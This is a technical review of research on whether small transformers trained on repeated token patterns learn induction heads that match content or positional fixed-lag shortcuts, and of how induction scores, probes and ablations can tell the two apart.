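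With the minimum gap held constant, accuracy on unequal gaps tended to increase as the maximum gap increased. With more triggers, the models needed a wider range of gaps to reach high accuracy. Both trends agree with the theory.

The mistakes provide more specific evidence, because the theory predicts which wrong tokens the model should output. One is the token in the middle of the sequence, which the halfway rule selects. The other is the token in slot ℓ_min + 2, where the answer is when the gap is as short as training allows. This second error comes from one of the smaller links, from the trigger token to the slots where answers occurred in training. The link does not depend on where the second trigger is, and it is strongest for the shortest gap. Like matching, it weakens as the number of triggers grows, so this error should occur mainly when there are few triggers.

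Both errors declined as the maximum gap increased, and the middle-token error was most common when the range was narrow. The counts include cases in which the token in the suspect slot happened to be correct, so the rates somewhat overstate how often the models made these errors.

In the second experiment, which is closer to ordinary practice, Kawata and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, updating all its weights together with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. They removed the previous-token code, so the model had to learn that step itself. The task used one trigger and a vocabulary of 32. The minimum gap ranged from 4 to 20 and the maximum from 4 to 40, in steps of 4, and each model had 32,768 training sequences. Training stopped once accuracy on new sequences with equal gaps exceeded 90 per cent.

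Greater diversity again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both positional errors, but more gradually than in the one-layer model. Because every model had to pass the same 90 per cent mark, the differences on unequal gaps are unlikely to reflect how well the models had learned the training task. Because of the stopping rule, it is unclear whether longer training would have moved the models towards matching or reinforced the shortcut.

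### How far the simplified training can be trusted

The theory departs furthest from practice in its two-step procedure, which measures only which mechanism is strengthened more at the start, when the model gets almost everything wrong. In longer training, the mechanism with the early lead might soon produce correct answers and leave little loss for the other to reduce. It might also lose its lead later, as in experiments by Aditya Singh and colleagues, where the first layer contributed directly to the answer before the induction circuit took over. The three-layer experiment suggests that the effect of diversity persists in ordinary training, but the theory doesn't explain why.

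The theory probably also overstates how readily training selects matching, because it supplies the previous-token code. An ordinary transformer must form a previous-token head before its second layer has anything to match, while a positional link needs only one head and can start to grow immediately. Kawata and colleagues leave joint training of the two layers to future work.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed two-layer training in a setting where this competition hardly arises. The model receives a list of items with their labels and a single query. The query has no position code, and in their experiments the relevant pair is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so no positional link can lead from the query to the answer. They prove that when a modified transformer starts with all weights at zero, training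 under these conditions changes the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is.

Three of those directions are enough for an induction head: one for the previous-token step, one for matching and one for copying the label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the loss fell in much the same way and slightly sooner, so matching can emerge without help from a positional rule.

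They also prove that, in this reduced model, the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. This complicates the advice about longer gaps. In Kawata and colleagues' ratio, longer gaps help matching *relative to position*, but if the result of Muşat and colleagues carries over, they also make matching slower to learn. A short training run on long sequences might then produce neither mechanism.

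### Whether a relative encoding removes the shortcut

Kawata and colleagues use absolute positions throughout and leave relative encodings to future work. Switching to relative encodings would matter on their data. With a single gap length ℓ, a head with a relative encoding can look back ℓ + 1 places, but no single lag works once the gaps vary. A relative encoding therefore rules out the simplest form of the halfway rule, the table of absolute slots, but it lets a head use a fixed lag instead, which works on a repeated-pattern task with a constant period.

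Training does find such lags. In the preprint *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to copy the token K places before the last one, for K from 1 to 3. The training sequences had 8 to 16 random tokens from a vocabulary of 20. One version used RoPE and the other used an absolute encoding that learns a separate vector for each position. At K = 1, both were perfect at training lengths. On longer sequences, the absolute version dropped to about 7 per cent, close to the chance level of 5 per cent, while the RoPE version still scored 83 per cent at 48 tokens. For all three values of K, the RoPE version's attention peaked at the correct lag in every run and at every length.

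The trained RoPE heads resemble the fixed-lag head that Chen and colleagues built by hand from a constant component shared by all tokens and a query rotated in advance. Singh and colleagues found that at K = 2 and K = 3, a component common to all tokens made up at least 80 per cent of the squared length of the keys and queries, compared with under 2 per cent if they had no shared direction. The common part of the queries was also rotated by about the amount the construction needs. (At K = 1, the head used a somewhat different arrangement.) Gradient descent therefore produces the construction, at least at short lags, when it helps predict the training data.

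RoPE scores depend on position only through distance, so the peak stays at the same lag in longer sequences, though it gets lower as attention is spread over more positions. At K = 3, the curve Singh and colleagues fitted puts about 87 per cent of the attention on the target at 16 tokens and 69 per cent at 48. The absolute encoding fails because the model trains on at most 16 tokens and never learns the vectors for later positions.

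Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, trained to copy from three places back at every position. With RoPE, the model was still perfect at 48 tokens. With absolute positions, its accuracy fell to 37 per cent, because it still worked only within the training range, which covered about a third of the positions.

Learning the lag is the correct solution to this task, but in a repeated-pattern task with a constant period, the same head would be the shortcut. "Generalize" in the paper's title refers only to longer sequences, which are a poor test of content matching. A RoPE model that has learned to look back P − 1 places will still succeed on sequences with more copies of the motif at the same period. A model with learned absolute positions is likely to fail on longer sequences whichever mechanism it uses, because an induction circuit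 also needs a previous-token head, and that head has no useful position embeddings beyond the training range. Changing the period while keeping the sequence within the training length avoids both problems.

Not every relative encoding makes every lag equally easy. Singh and colleagues also tried ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows steadily with distance. It reached about 97 per cent at K = 1 but only 11 to 13 per cent at K = 2, because the penalty always favours the nearest token and a single head cannot select one further back. A one-layer ALiBi model would therefore have difficulty with the fixed-lag rule at any realistic period, though a model with more layers might pass a token forward one place at a time. An encoding that learns a separate adjustment for each distance, in the style of Google's T5 model, could select either lag.

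A head can also choose between lags. In another test, a special token at the end of the sequence indicated whether to copy from one place back or from three, and a single RoPE head solved this perfectly on lengths from the training range. When gaps or periods vary, a later head could select the appropriate lag in a similar way if an earlier layer could write the period, or the length of the sequence, into the current position's vector. Singh and colleagues did not test this, and none of their experiments involve content matching.

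Relative encodings also help the mechanism that the task is meant to detect, because the previous-token head is a fixed-lag head with a lag of one. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) studied how a two-layer transformer learns this head from artificial text in which each trigger token has the same successor throughout a sequence. Like Kawata and colleagues, they calculated the effect of one gradient step per matrix.

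With absolute positions, the model has to learn a separate link from every slot to the one before it. By a theorem that Wang and Sato take from earlier work by Alberto Bietti and colleagues, the link from slot *t* to slot *t* − 1 has a strength roughly proportional to

$$\frac{P(\text{first trigger in slot } t-1)}{t},$$

so the links late in the sequence are weak. With the simplified relative encoding that Wang and Sato use, "one place back" has the same code everywhere, and the contributions from all slots add up. When they trained both versions on sequences of 256 tokens, the absolute one failed to learn most of the previous-token links beyond slot 128. The relative one learned over 90 per cent of the links it needed. The advantage has a limit, because in their encoding each link starts from the identity of the current token. If a token never occurred in training, it has no link, and only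 the absolute version can then attend to the previous token.

This pooling also decides the outcome in Kawata and colleagues' theory, which suggests what a relative encoding should do in a repeated-pattern task. If the period P never changes, every scored position in every sequence strengthens attention at the same lag, P − 1, so the shortcut should be at least as easy to learn as with absolute positions. If the period varies, each sequence strengthens only the lag for its own period, but every sequence strengthens the previous-token head and the matching step. The spread of periods would then matter in the same way as the spread of gap lengths in the max-sum ratio. This extrapolates from separate results, and none of these papers proves it for a transformer that has to learn both layers.

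## Small transformers trained on repeated patterns and then examined

There is no proof for ordinary transformers, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Four small studies trained models on repeated patterns and then examined what the models had learned. Only one is a research paper. The others are two informal experiments and a personal project, so their designs deserve more attention than their conclusions.

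### What a changed period would reveal

Suppose a model learns the fixed-lag rule on eight-token motifs and then receives sequences with a different period, Q. The rule still copies the token seven places back, which is now Q − 8 places past the correct one in the repeating pattern. If the motif's tokens are all different, the rule's output at each new period is therefore predictable.

| Test period Q | What a rule learned at period 8 predicts |
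|---|---|
| 6 | The token before the current one |
| 7 | The current token again |
| 9 | The token one place after the correct one |
| 4 | The correct token |

When a model does worse at a new period, its errors are much better evidence of the cause than the drop in accuracy, which could happen for many reasons. If a model trained at period 8 keeps repeating the current token at period 7, for example, it is almost certainly copying the token seven places back.

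The last row shows a test that can mislead a designer, because a pattern that repeats every four tokens also repeats every eight. The fixed-lag rule therefore passes whenever the test period divides the training period. Test sequences should also be no longer than the training sequences, because positions the model hasn't seen in training can cause separate errors.

If the model passes, it isn't relying on one memorised lag, though it may still be inferring the period.

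### Four blocks of six letters

A hobbyist trained three very small attention-only transformers on sequences of 24 letters, in which a random block of six letters appeared four times. The models had four heads per layer and between 5,000 and 10,000 weights. One had two layers, another had one, and the third had one layer with "smeared keys", a method that Olsson and colleagues used to make induction possible in a single layer by blending neighbouring keys.

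After 10,000 training steps, neither model had mastered the task. The average loss on new sequences was 1.24 for the smeared model and 1.40 for the two-layer model. Guessing uniformly among 26 letters would give a loss of ln 26, or about 3.26. If the averages include the unpredictable first block, perfect copying would give a loss between 0.7 and 0.8.

The hobbyist concluded from the attention patterns and weights that two heads in the smeared model copied the letter five places back, which is the fixed lag for a period of six. The other two heads lowered the probability of the last few letters. This helps when a block has only six letters, because ruling out three of them halves the options, but it hurts when a letter occurs twice in a row. On blocks such as AABBCC, the loss rose to 2.31 in both models, although a pure fixed-lag rule would copy those blocks perfectly.

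The attention patterns alone can't establish that the model uses a fixed lag, because an induction head should also attend five places back in these sequences. Smeared keys make such a head possible in this model. The hobbyist did not change the block length but ran another relevant test.

The test sequences began with two different blocks, such as XYZRST followed by ABCDEF. The hobbyist then measured the loss on two possible continuations, expecting it to be lower for the more recent block in the smeared model and for the first block in the two-layer model.

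| Last 12 letters | Smeared one-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Both preferences were as expected, so the two models had learned different things despite similar test losses. The results can also be compared with content matching, though the hobbyist did not do this. The model predicts each letter after seeing the correct ones before it. From the second letter of either continuation, the current letter has an earlier occurrence to match, so an induction head should do well on both.

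The two-layer model had a loss of 6.42, far worse than guessing, so it must have given high probability to wrong letters, presumably those of the first block. It seems to have copied from the first block by position, regardless of the current letter. The hobbyist's explanation was that the second layer used the first to find the earliest occurrence of the next letter, though he or she was less certain of this than of the other two explanations. However, a search based on the current letter should have found the B after the A.

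The smeared model's results don't quite fit a fixed lag either. In the first continuation, copying from five places back gives ABCDEF where the correct letters are XYZRST, so the rule gets six of the twelve letters wrong. The measured average loss was 0.99, but if the model only guessed at those six letters, it would be at least 1.63 even with perfect predictions for the rest.

The model may have partly matched letters, or its heads may also have attended 11 places back. In long enough training sequences, the letter there is always the same as the one five places back, so attending there would still be a positional shortcut, with two lags instead of one. A test with seven-letter blocks would separate these explanations, because both lags would then point to wrong letters.

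The plain one-layer model copied from roughly the last ten letters, favouring the nearest, and did not learn the fixed lag. A single head can represent the fixed-lag rule, but models don't always learn it in training. The hobbyist used strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and may have kept the attention from becoming sharp enough.

### Motifs of exactly eight tokens

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Induction in a Tiny Transformer*, Mooraj trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads on sequences of 32 tokens. Each sequence was an eight-token motif, drawn from a vocabulary of 20, repeated four times in a row. The model reached perfect accuracy, and Mooraj concluded that it had used a position-dependent shortcut instead of an induction circuit. This may be correct, but the experiments don't favour the shortcut over induction.

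Mooraj first measured how much attention the heads paid to slot *i* − P, and found little more than uniform attention would give. That slot holds the previous occurrence of the current token, but an induction head attends to the slot after it, *i* − P + 1. A perfect induction head would therefore also score close to zero on this measurement. (The formula is right if *i* means the slot of the token to be predicted, but the attention must then come from slot *i* − 1.)

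The attention maps are better evidence. Mooraj describes them as diffuse, with more weight on recent tokens and no clear diagonal stripe. But the fixed-lag rule also needs sharp attention, seven places back, and would produce the same stripe as induction. If all the heads were this diffuse, neither mechanism obviously explains the perfect accuracy.

In the second experiment, Mooraj removed the position embeddings, and accuracy fell almost to chance. A fixed-lag head would fail without them, but so would the previous-token head that the induction circuit depends on. Wang and Sato show that a transformer can perform induction without position encoding, but their construction has three layers and Mooraj's model had two. Mooraj's model was also trained with the embeddings, so removing them afterwards could disrupt almost any mechanism it had learned.

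Mooraj then shifted the sequences cyclically and found no effect. Moving the first token of ABCDEFGH repeated four times to the end gives BCDEFGHA repeated four times. This is an ordinary training sequence with a different motif, so any rule that works in training also works on the shifted sequences, including a table of absolute positions.

Random prefixes also left performance intact. A prefix shifts both copies of the motif by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change, and both the fixed-lag rule and content matching should still work. The result does count against a rule of always copying from the absolute positions of the first block, which the two-layer model in the six-letter experiment seems to have used.

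Mooraj's perfect accuracy might be better evidence for the positional account than these interventions, if it includes the first token of the second copy, which matching usually can't predict. Perfect accuracy on motifs with repeated tokens would also count against matching on the current token alone. If Mooraj drew the eight tokens independently from 20, about 80 per cent of the motifs contain a repeat. Mooraj reports neither the accuracy at each slot nor the sampling method.

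Testing the model on a different period would show whether it copies from a fixed lag or uses induction. On seven-token motifs, a model that always copies from seven places back would repeat the current token every time. Mooraj reports no test at any period other than eight.

### Block lengths from 16 to 48 tokens

In another informal experiment, from 2026, the researcher used a vocabulary of 256 and drew a new block length between 16 and 48 for every sequence, so a model could not solve the task by always copying from the same distance back. The researcher compared a one-layer model with two heads to an ordinary two-layer model, measuring the loss on the second half of each sequence, where the block repeats.

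The one-layer model's loss fell from 5.7, slightly worse than a uniform guess, to 2.8 and stayed there. A loss of 2.8 corresponds to choosing among about 16 equally likely tokens. Both heads attended to a broad region about one block length back, and the induction score stayed near 0.06. This score is consistent with the loss, since a head that spreads its attention evenly over 16 positions gives each about 0.06.

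The researcher interpreted this as a weak positional shortcut, and a short calculation supports that reading. A model that knows which tokens are in the block, but nothing about their order, has an average loss of about 3.4. Position allows it to do better. The shortest block has 16 tokens, so the token to copy is always at least 15 places back. If the block's tokens are all different, none of the last 15 tokens in the sequence can come next, which leaves P − 15 candidates in a block of length P. With all block lengths equally likely, the average loss is

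$$\frac{1}{33}\sum_{k=1}^{33}\ln k \approx 2.6.$$

A model can therefore reach a loss slightly below 2.8 without comparing any tokens, by favouring tokens from the right region and ruling out recent ones, much as two heads in the six-letter experiment did. A large fall in loss on a task with varied periods is not by itself evidence of induction.

The two-layer model's loss eventually fell close to zero. By then it had almost no dependence on any broad region, because its attention formed a sharp diagonal at the expected positions. A third model, which had only one layer but let its second head read the first head's output, also learned to copy, though less precisely. The plain one-layer model evidently lacked a way for one head to use another's result, which the induction circuit requires.

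A reader objected that the task still doesn't require token matching. The sequence is periodic, so a model could infer the block length and copy the token that many positions back. The researcher agreed that the data allow this, but said the question was which circuit the model used, and that attention patterns, induction scores and ablations would answer it.

Attention patterns and induction scores can't distinguish an induction head from a head that has inferred the correct period here, because both attend to the same position. The ablations are more useful. The researcher corrupted the inputs to the queries, keys and values separately, and corrupting the key input raised the loss most. An induction head needs keys that contain the identity of the preceding token, whereas a head that counts back an inferred distance needs that distance in its query. The result therefore favours matching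 but doesn't prove it, because corrupting the keys may also damage information about position.

Another check is to find where in the network the answer first appears. Maitra and colleagues did this for models of two to 16 layers, trained on their task with random motif lengths and start positions. They fitted a linear probe, a simple readout that predicts the next token from the vectors after a given layer. In models with ordinary attention, the probe on the first layer was right 0.86 per cent of the time on new data, against 0.78 per cent for chance. On a fixed-period task, a fixed-lag head in the first layer would make the next token readable there, so the same probe could expose the shortcut in a deeper model. The probe needs separate test data because its accuracy on the data used for fitting was about 4 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for a weak signal.

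### Motifs planted in random filler

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) broke up the periodic sequence. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. Song, Xu and Zhong drew a motif of 10 to 19 tokens, placed two copies of it at random and filled the remaining slots with random tokens. The second copy could come anywhere from 10 to 53 places after the first. The best single lag points to the right token at only about 5 per cent of the scored positions.

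Their main model was close to the smallest that can run the induction circuit, with two attention layers of one head each, RoPE and no feed-forward layers. They compared it with a one-layer model on the same data, then tested both on motifs of 25 tokens. They also made some tokens much more common than others in training, but made all tokens equally likely in the test.

The one-layer model learned only which tokens were common. The two-layer model began the same way, but around step 2,000 it abruptly learned to copy, both on sequences like those in training and on the out-of-distribution test.

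Two copies of a 25-token motif in a 64-token sequence are 25 to 38 places apart, and training covered all of those distances, so the longer motifs do not make this a changed-period test. The model's success shows that its copying rule doesn't depend on the motif lengths or token frequencies in the training data. The evidence that the model compares tokens comes mainly from its weights.

Song and colleagues examined the two heads separately. After training, the first-layer head attended to the previous token even on completely random sequences. To test the second head, they took the vectors for the tokens alone, without position or context, and passed them through the combined weights of the two heads. For tokens *j* and *j*′ with vectors *e*, the matching score is

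$$e_j^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}\, e_{j'}.$$

Here *W*<sub>OV</sub> is the matrix the first head uses to write its output, and *W*<sub>QK</sub> is the matrix the second head uses to compare vectors. Song and colleagues checked whether each token scored highest when paired with itself. This matching emerged during training along with the ability to copy on the test data. The calculation doesn't include positions, so there is no reason to expect a purely positional rule to produce this result.

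The remaining alternative is that the model infers the distance between the copies and counts back, which seems unlikely here. D'Angelo and colleagues' two-layer attention-only models could not solve a task that required inferring a distance, and the weights that Song and colleagues measured are the ones required for token matching.

### Memorising a small pool of motifs

In a variation on the experiment, Song and colleagues drew the motifs from a fixed pool instead of generating a new one for each sequence. As they reduced the pool from 1,000 motifs to 750, the model needed more training steps to learn the copying rule. With fewer than about 740, it did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps. It could still achieve low error on the training motifs by memorising them, especially when the pool was very small.

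A model that has memorised the pool can use a shortcut that doesn't depend on position. After a few tokens, it can recognise the motif and supply the rest from its weights, without using the earlier copy. It should also predict the later part of the *first* copy, which a model that relies on copying cannot do, so scoring the first copy separately would be a simple way to detect memorisation. Song and colleagues detected it with their out-of-distribution test, and found that the memorising models had very different attention patterns.

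The threshold of 740 applies to one small model and one training budget. With longer training, the model might have learned the rule from fewer motifs, and a larger model might have memorised more of them. Memorisation is a risk when a designer generates a small dataset once and trains on it repeatedly. Drawing a fresh motif for every sequence easily avoids this, because there are about 309 million possible six-letter blocks.

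### Models tested at new periods

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to a changed-period test in an appendix to *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, a preprint mainly about combinations of two periodic sequences. They trained two transformers, one with RoPE and one with an absolute encoding made of sine waves, to continue repeating strings of digits with periods of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. They then tested both models on period 7, inside the training range, and on periods 2, 3, 11 and 12, outside it.

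Both models were almost perfect at the training periods. At period 7 the RoPE model stayed accurate, while the absolute model did much worse. The RoPE model must therefore have learned something more general than switching between the six lags it had used in training, because period 7 requires a lag of six places, which was not among them.

That could be either matching or period inference. If Liu and colleagues drew the digits independently, about 94 per cent of seven-digit motifs repeat a digit, so high accuracy requires either matching on more than the current digit or knowing something about the period.

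Outside the training range, the RoPE model's accuracy fell somewhat and the absolute model's fell much further. Some of the RoPE model's decline at periods 11 and 12 may come from the vocabulary, since a motif of that length must repeat at least one of the ten digits.

The absolute model's one apparent success was about 80 per cent accuracy at period 2. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the even periods in training and rightly do not count it as generalisation. A sequence with period 2 also has periods 4, 6, 8 and 10, so four of the six lags from training give the correct digit. Testing a period-8 model at period 4 has the same problem.

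In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), transformers learned to continue sequences from simple arithmetic generators, which eventually repeat with a period that depends on their settings. In a run on sequences of 512 numbers with a mixture of periods, the model memorised the sequences with periods below 512 early in training. When the training data contained only periods below 256, the model failed to generalise. The shortcut was memorisation and the intended rule was arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't test for a fixed lag, but it does show that training on a restricted set of periods can keep a model from learning the intended rule.

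None of these experiments trains a model at one period and tests it at another. Kawata and colleagues came close in their single-query task, training on equal gaps and testing on unequal ones.

### How well the four studies separate position from content

Song and colleagues best separate token matching from positional shortcuts. They varied the distance between copies so widely that a fixed lag was almost useless, and they measured token matching in the weights with position removed. The experiment with blocks of 16 to 48 tokens is second best. A fixed lag fails there too, but the sequences are strictly periodic, so the model could infer the period instead of matching tokens, and only one ablation provides evidence against this.

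The six-letter experiment ranks third. Its data allow a fixed-lag rule, and the attention patterns look the same under that rule and induction. It ranks above Mooraj's project because its test with two different blocks could have produced evidence against either account, and the results complicated both of the hobbyist's explanations. Mooraj's project comes last because its interventions affect the fixed-lag rule and induction alike. However, Mooraj's model could be tested on a different period without retraining, and a single evaluation on seven-token motifs would provide more direct evidence of a fixed lag than any of the four studies has so far.

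## What attention scores on repeated random tokens can show

Researchers also run repeated random tokens through models trained on ordinary text to look for induction heads. They compute each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token P − 1 places back, and treat the heads with the highest scores as candidates. But the score measures only where a head attends, so a head that always attends P − 1 places back, whatever the tokens are, gets a perfect score.

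### A perfect score without matching

Suppose a head puts all its attention on the token L places back. On back-to-back copies of a motif of length P, its induction score is

$$\text{score}(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P = L+1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An ideal induction head scores 1 at every repeat period P. A positional head that always attends L tokens back scores 1 when P = L + 1 and 0 at any other period, so the score can't distinguish the two heads at P = L + 1.

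Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a score of this kind at a single period in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traces how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. They found 26 heads that take part. To check which of these were induction heads, they wrote a sequence of 100 random tokens twice and measured each head's attention to the token 99 places back. They also measured attention to the token 100 places back, as a duplicate score for heads that attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token.

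A head that always attends 99 positions back would get the highest possible induction score on this test. If the repeated sequence were 99 tokens long, the same head would get a perfect duplicate score and an induction score of zero, and at 60 tokens it would get neither label.

Adding a test for copying doesn't rule out the lag-99 head if it copies the token it attends to. Wang and colleagues measured how much each head's output raised the logit of the correct next token on the same repeated sequences. The lag-99 head would pass this test because the token it copies is the correct one. It would also pass the copying test that Olsson and colleagues ran on unrepeated tokens, since that test doesn't measure what determines where a head attends.

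The two heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9 (layer number first), are almost certainly not false positives of this kind, because heads locked to a lag of 99 could not produce their attention pattern in the sentence about Mary and John. They attend from the second *John* to the word after the first one, which is five places back, or seven when the names are swapped at the start.

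Wang and colleagues also traced what these heads depend on using path patching, which replaces one head's output along a chosen route with its output on a different sentence. Two earlier heads, 4.11 and 2.2, clearly affected the answer through the induction heads' keys. These were also the heads that attended most to the previous token on random sequences. An induction head needs this input, unlike a fixed-lag head. They found no significant effect through the queries, where the pointer-arithmetic mechanism would receive its information. They left out a more thorough analysis of the weights for lack of time.

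Tests on random tokens can also miss a relevant head. Head 0.10 attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name in ordinary text, but its duplicate score on random tokens did not stand out.

### Checks that a fixed-lag head fails

The simplest check is to compute the score at several periods, such as 60, 83 and 100, and report each result separately. A head that always attends 99 tokens back scores 0, 0 and 1. The periods should not be multiples of one another if the score counts matches in all earlier copies, as Olsson and colleagues' version does. On their 25-token sequences, a head that attends 49 tokens back also reaches a valid target from the third copy onwards.

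Another check uses random tokens that don't repeat. A fixed-lag head still attends P − 1 places back, but an induction head has no earlier match to find and should no longer score highly. This control requires changing only the data, and it gives a baseline for every head at the lag used for the induction score.

A head that infers the period from the sequence would pass both checks. To catch it, the repeats have to come at unequal distances *within* a sequence. Take three pairs of tokens, K D, W R and M F, and write them again in the opposite order:

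K D W R M F M F W R K D

The token to attend to is one place back from the second M, five places back from the second W, and nine places back from the second K. No single distance works for all three, so the score's target has to be identified by content, as in the definition by Ji-An and colleagues. Longer blocks would be a fairer test of heads that match on two or more tokens, because the token before each pair has changed. The order of the blocks should also vary between sequences.

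### How many heads attend at a constant distance

A false positive is much more likely in a small model trained on repeats with a constant period than in a pretrained language model. The small model's training directly rewards attention at the lag that the score measures. Attending exactly 99 places back has no obvious use in ordinary text, so a false positive in a pretrained model would require a coincidence.

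The size of the coincidence depends on which constant distances pretrained heads use. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for heads that attend at a constant distance in three open models with RoPE. They call the pattern a slash because it appears as a diagonal line on a plot of attention weights. They averaged each head's attention at a given distance over 500 long documents, cut to 6,000 tokens each, and repeated the measurement on 500 sequences of random tokens.

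Cheng and colleagues found many heads whose average attention on the documents exceeded 0.1 at distances from 0 to 4. Most of these attended to the current or previous token. The table gives approximate false-positive scores derived from their random-token results. Each entry is the highest average attention at that lag among the heads for which they give individual figures.

| Motif length P | Lag that the induction score reads | Gemma-7B | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
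|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.749 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.352 | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.172 | 0.125 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.205 |

Very short motifs are a bad choice for labelling heads. With a two-token motif, a good previous-token head would look like a nearly perfect induction head. At five tokens, the highest of these scores is about 0.2, which is still high enough for a search with a low cut-off to mislabel the head.

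Random tokens don't suppress positional heads, so using them doesn't rule out that a head is positional. These heads' attention at their characteristic distance was usually at least as high on random tokens as on real documents. For one previous-token head in Llama3, it rose from 0.333 on real documents to 0.749 on random tokens.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this persistence to the heads' queries and keys, which point in nearly the same direction for every token. In each model, a single direction accounted for over 90 per cent of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both, averaged over these heads. The attention scores therefore depend little on the tokens' identities, and RoPE's rotations determine which distance gets the highest score. The constant-component head that Chen and colleagues built by hand has the same arrangement.

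Cheng and colleagues searched distances from 500 to 5,000 tokens and found heads with a preferred distance in Llama3 and Qwen2.5. One head in Qwen2.5 favored the token 937 positions back, but its average attention there was only about 0.001. This is roughly five times what evenly spread attention would give, but far too little for the head to be mistaken for an induction head.

The study of attention at constant distances deliberately left out lags from 5 to 499, because attention between nearby words also reflects their meaning. The lag of 24 in the test by Olsson and colleagues and the lag of 99 in the GPT-2 study both fall in this gap. Attention at a constant distance drops quickly between lags 1 and 4 and is tiny beyond 500, so a head that attends strongly at exactly lag 99 would be surprising. These results don't rule one out, though, and GPT-2's absolute position encoding weakens the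 comparison further. Measuring the missing lags on unrepeated random tokens would largely avoid the problem of meaning and show whether a given model has such a head.

In the theoretical part of the same paper, however, Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces a previous-token head in a simplified two-layer transformer trained on the task itself, when each answer directly follows the item it belongs to. They argue that if the answer instead came some other fixed distance after its item, the same reasoning would give a head that attends back by that distance.

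### Induction scores and positional coupling

A different line of evidence comes from the weights. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, defines a number, ρ, for how strongly RoPE can affect a head. Let *G*(Δ) be the matrix that gives the attention score for two token vectors at distance Δ. With no rotation it is *G*(0). Then

$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta = 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots \text{ of } \frac{\lVert G(\Delta) - G(0)\rVert^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert^2},$$

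where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. If ρ is zero, distance has no effect on the head's attention scores at any of the sampled distances, whatever the input.

Bento compared ρ with induction scores in four RoPE models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Heads with higher induction scores tended to have lower ρ, with rank correlations of −0.74 in SmolLM2-135M, −0.71 in TinyLlama-1.1B, −0.59 in Mistral-7B and −0.55 in SmolLM2-1.7B. The ten heads with the highest induction scores all fell within the lowest 7 per cent of ρ values in TinyLlama, and within the lowest 14, 17 and 30 per cent in the other models.

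This is weak evidence that fixed-lag heads don't make up much of the top ten. A head that picks out one distance needs attention scores that change sharply between neighbouring distances, so its ρ should be high. If many of the top ten were fixed-lag heads, some of them should have had higher ρ values. The induction scores in this study also come from repeated random sequences, so they could include false positives. But heads with a high score and a high ρ would weaken the negative correlation, so they can't have produced it.

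The correlation is less informative than it looks, however. Previous-token heads depend heavily on position and have low induction scores at any normal motif length, so they would produce some negative correlation even if a few of the top heads were mislabelled. Where the top ten heads rank is better evidence, though in Mistral "the lowest 30 per cent" is still a wide range.

A low ρ doesn't prove that a head ignores position either, unless it is exactly zero. The formula weights every direction of the input equally, but real token vectors are far from evenly spread, and Cheng and colleagues found that they share a common direction in Gemma and Llama3. If the small positional part of a head's weights acts on that direction, it could affect attention much more than one would expect from ρ. Bento stresses that ρ measures what a head can do, not what it does on a given input. Bento's paper is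 a short, single-author workshop abstract, and its four correlations are not enough to support the claim that low ρ is *necessary* for induction.

### Probes and ablations

Evidence about what a head does has to come from interventions, and Maitra and colleagues designed an appendix to their paper around this point. They trained 192 models on their randomised task, using three random seeds for each combination of eight depths, from 2 to 16 layers, and eight strengths of the company's modification of attention.

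The modification changes each query and key by adding a multiple of its difference from the one at the previous position. Each key then carries some information about the token before it, so one layer can match and copy, much as with smeared keys. At strength zero, the model has ordinary attention and needs two layers to do this. Accuracy was about 99 per cent with ordinary attention and 88 to 94 per cent at strengths of 0.5 and above. Both kinds of model did well, so accuracy could not show which method a model had learned.

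Maitra and colleagues recorded attention to the previous token and to the induction target, but chose not to base their conclusions on either. They argue that a high induction score would provide no information about matching if the period were constant, and that a fixed-lag head can produce a high score even when periods vary.

That last reason is weaker than it sounds, because a head with a lag of 47 would attend to the target at only about 5 per cent of the scored positions, averaged over periods from 24 to 48. A head that infers the period is the more serious risk. Their other reason is practical, as the attention statistics were noisy and uninformative once the periods varied.

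The first evidence came from a linear probe of the first layer, which did barely better than chance in the models with ordinary attention. The probe was fitted on eight batches of data and scored on another eight, with four more used to choose how strongly to regularize its weights. In the modified models, at strengths of 0.5 and above, it was right 76 per cent of the time on average. The best fixed lag scores only 6.5 per cent on this data, so the modified first layer evidently found the answer some other way.

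Scoring the probe on the data used to fit it would have raised its accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points. That increase hardly matters when accuracy is 76 per cent, but with ordinary attention, the increase of about three points would have made a layer with no signal appear to have one.

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Maitra and colleagues therefore switched off the modification in one layer or every layer of trained models and measured how much accuracy fell. The table gives averages over strengths of 0.5 and above.

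| Number of layers | Drop when switched off everywhere | First layer only | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.878 | 0.000 |
| 16 | 0.895 | 0.805 | 0.000 |
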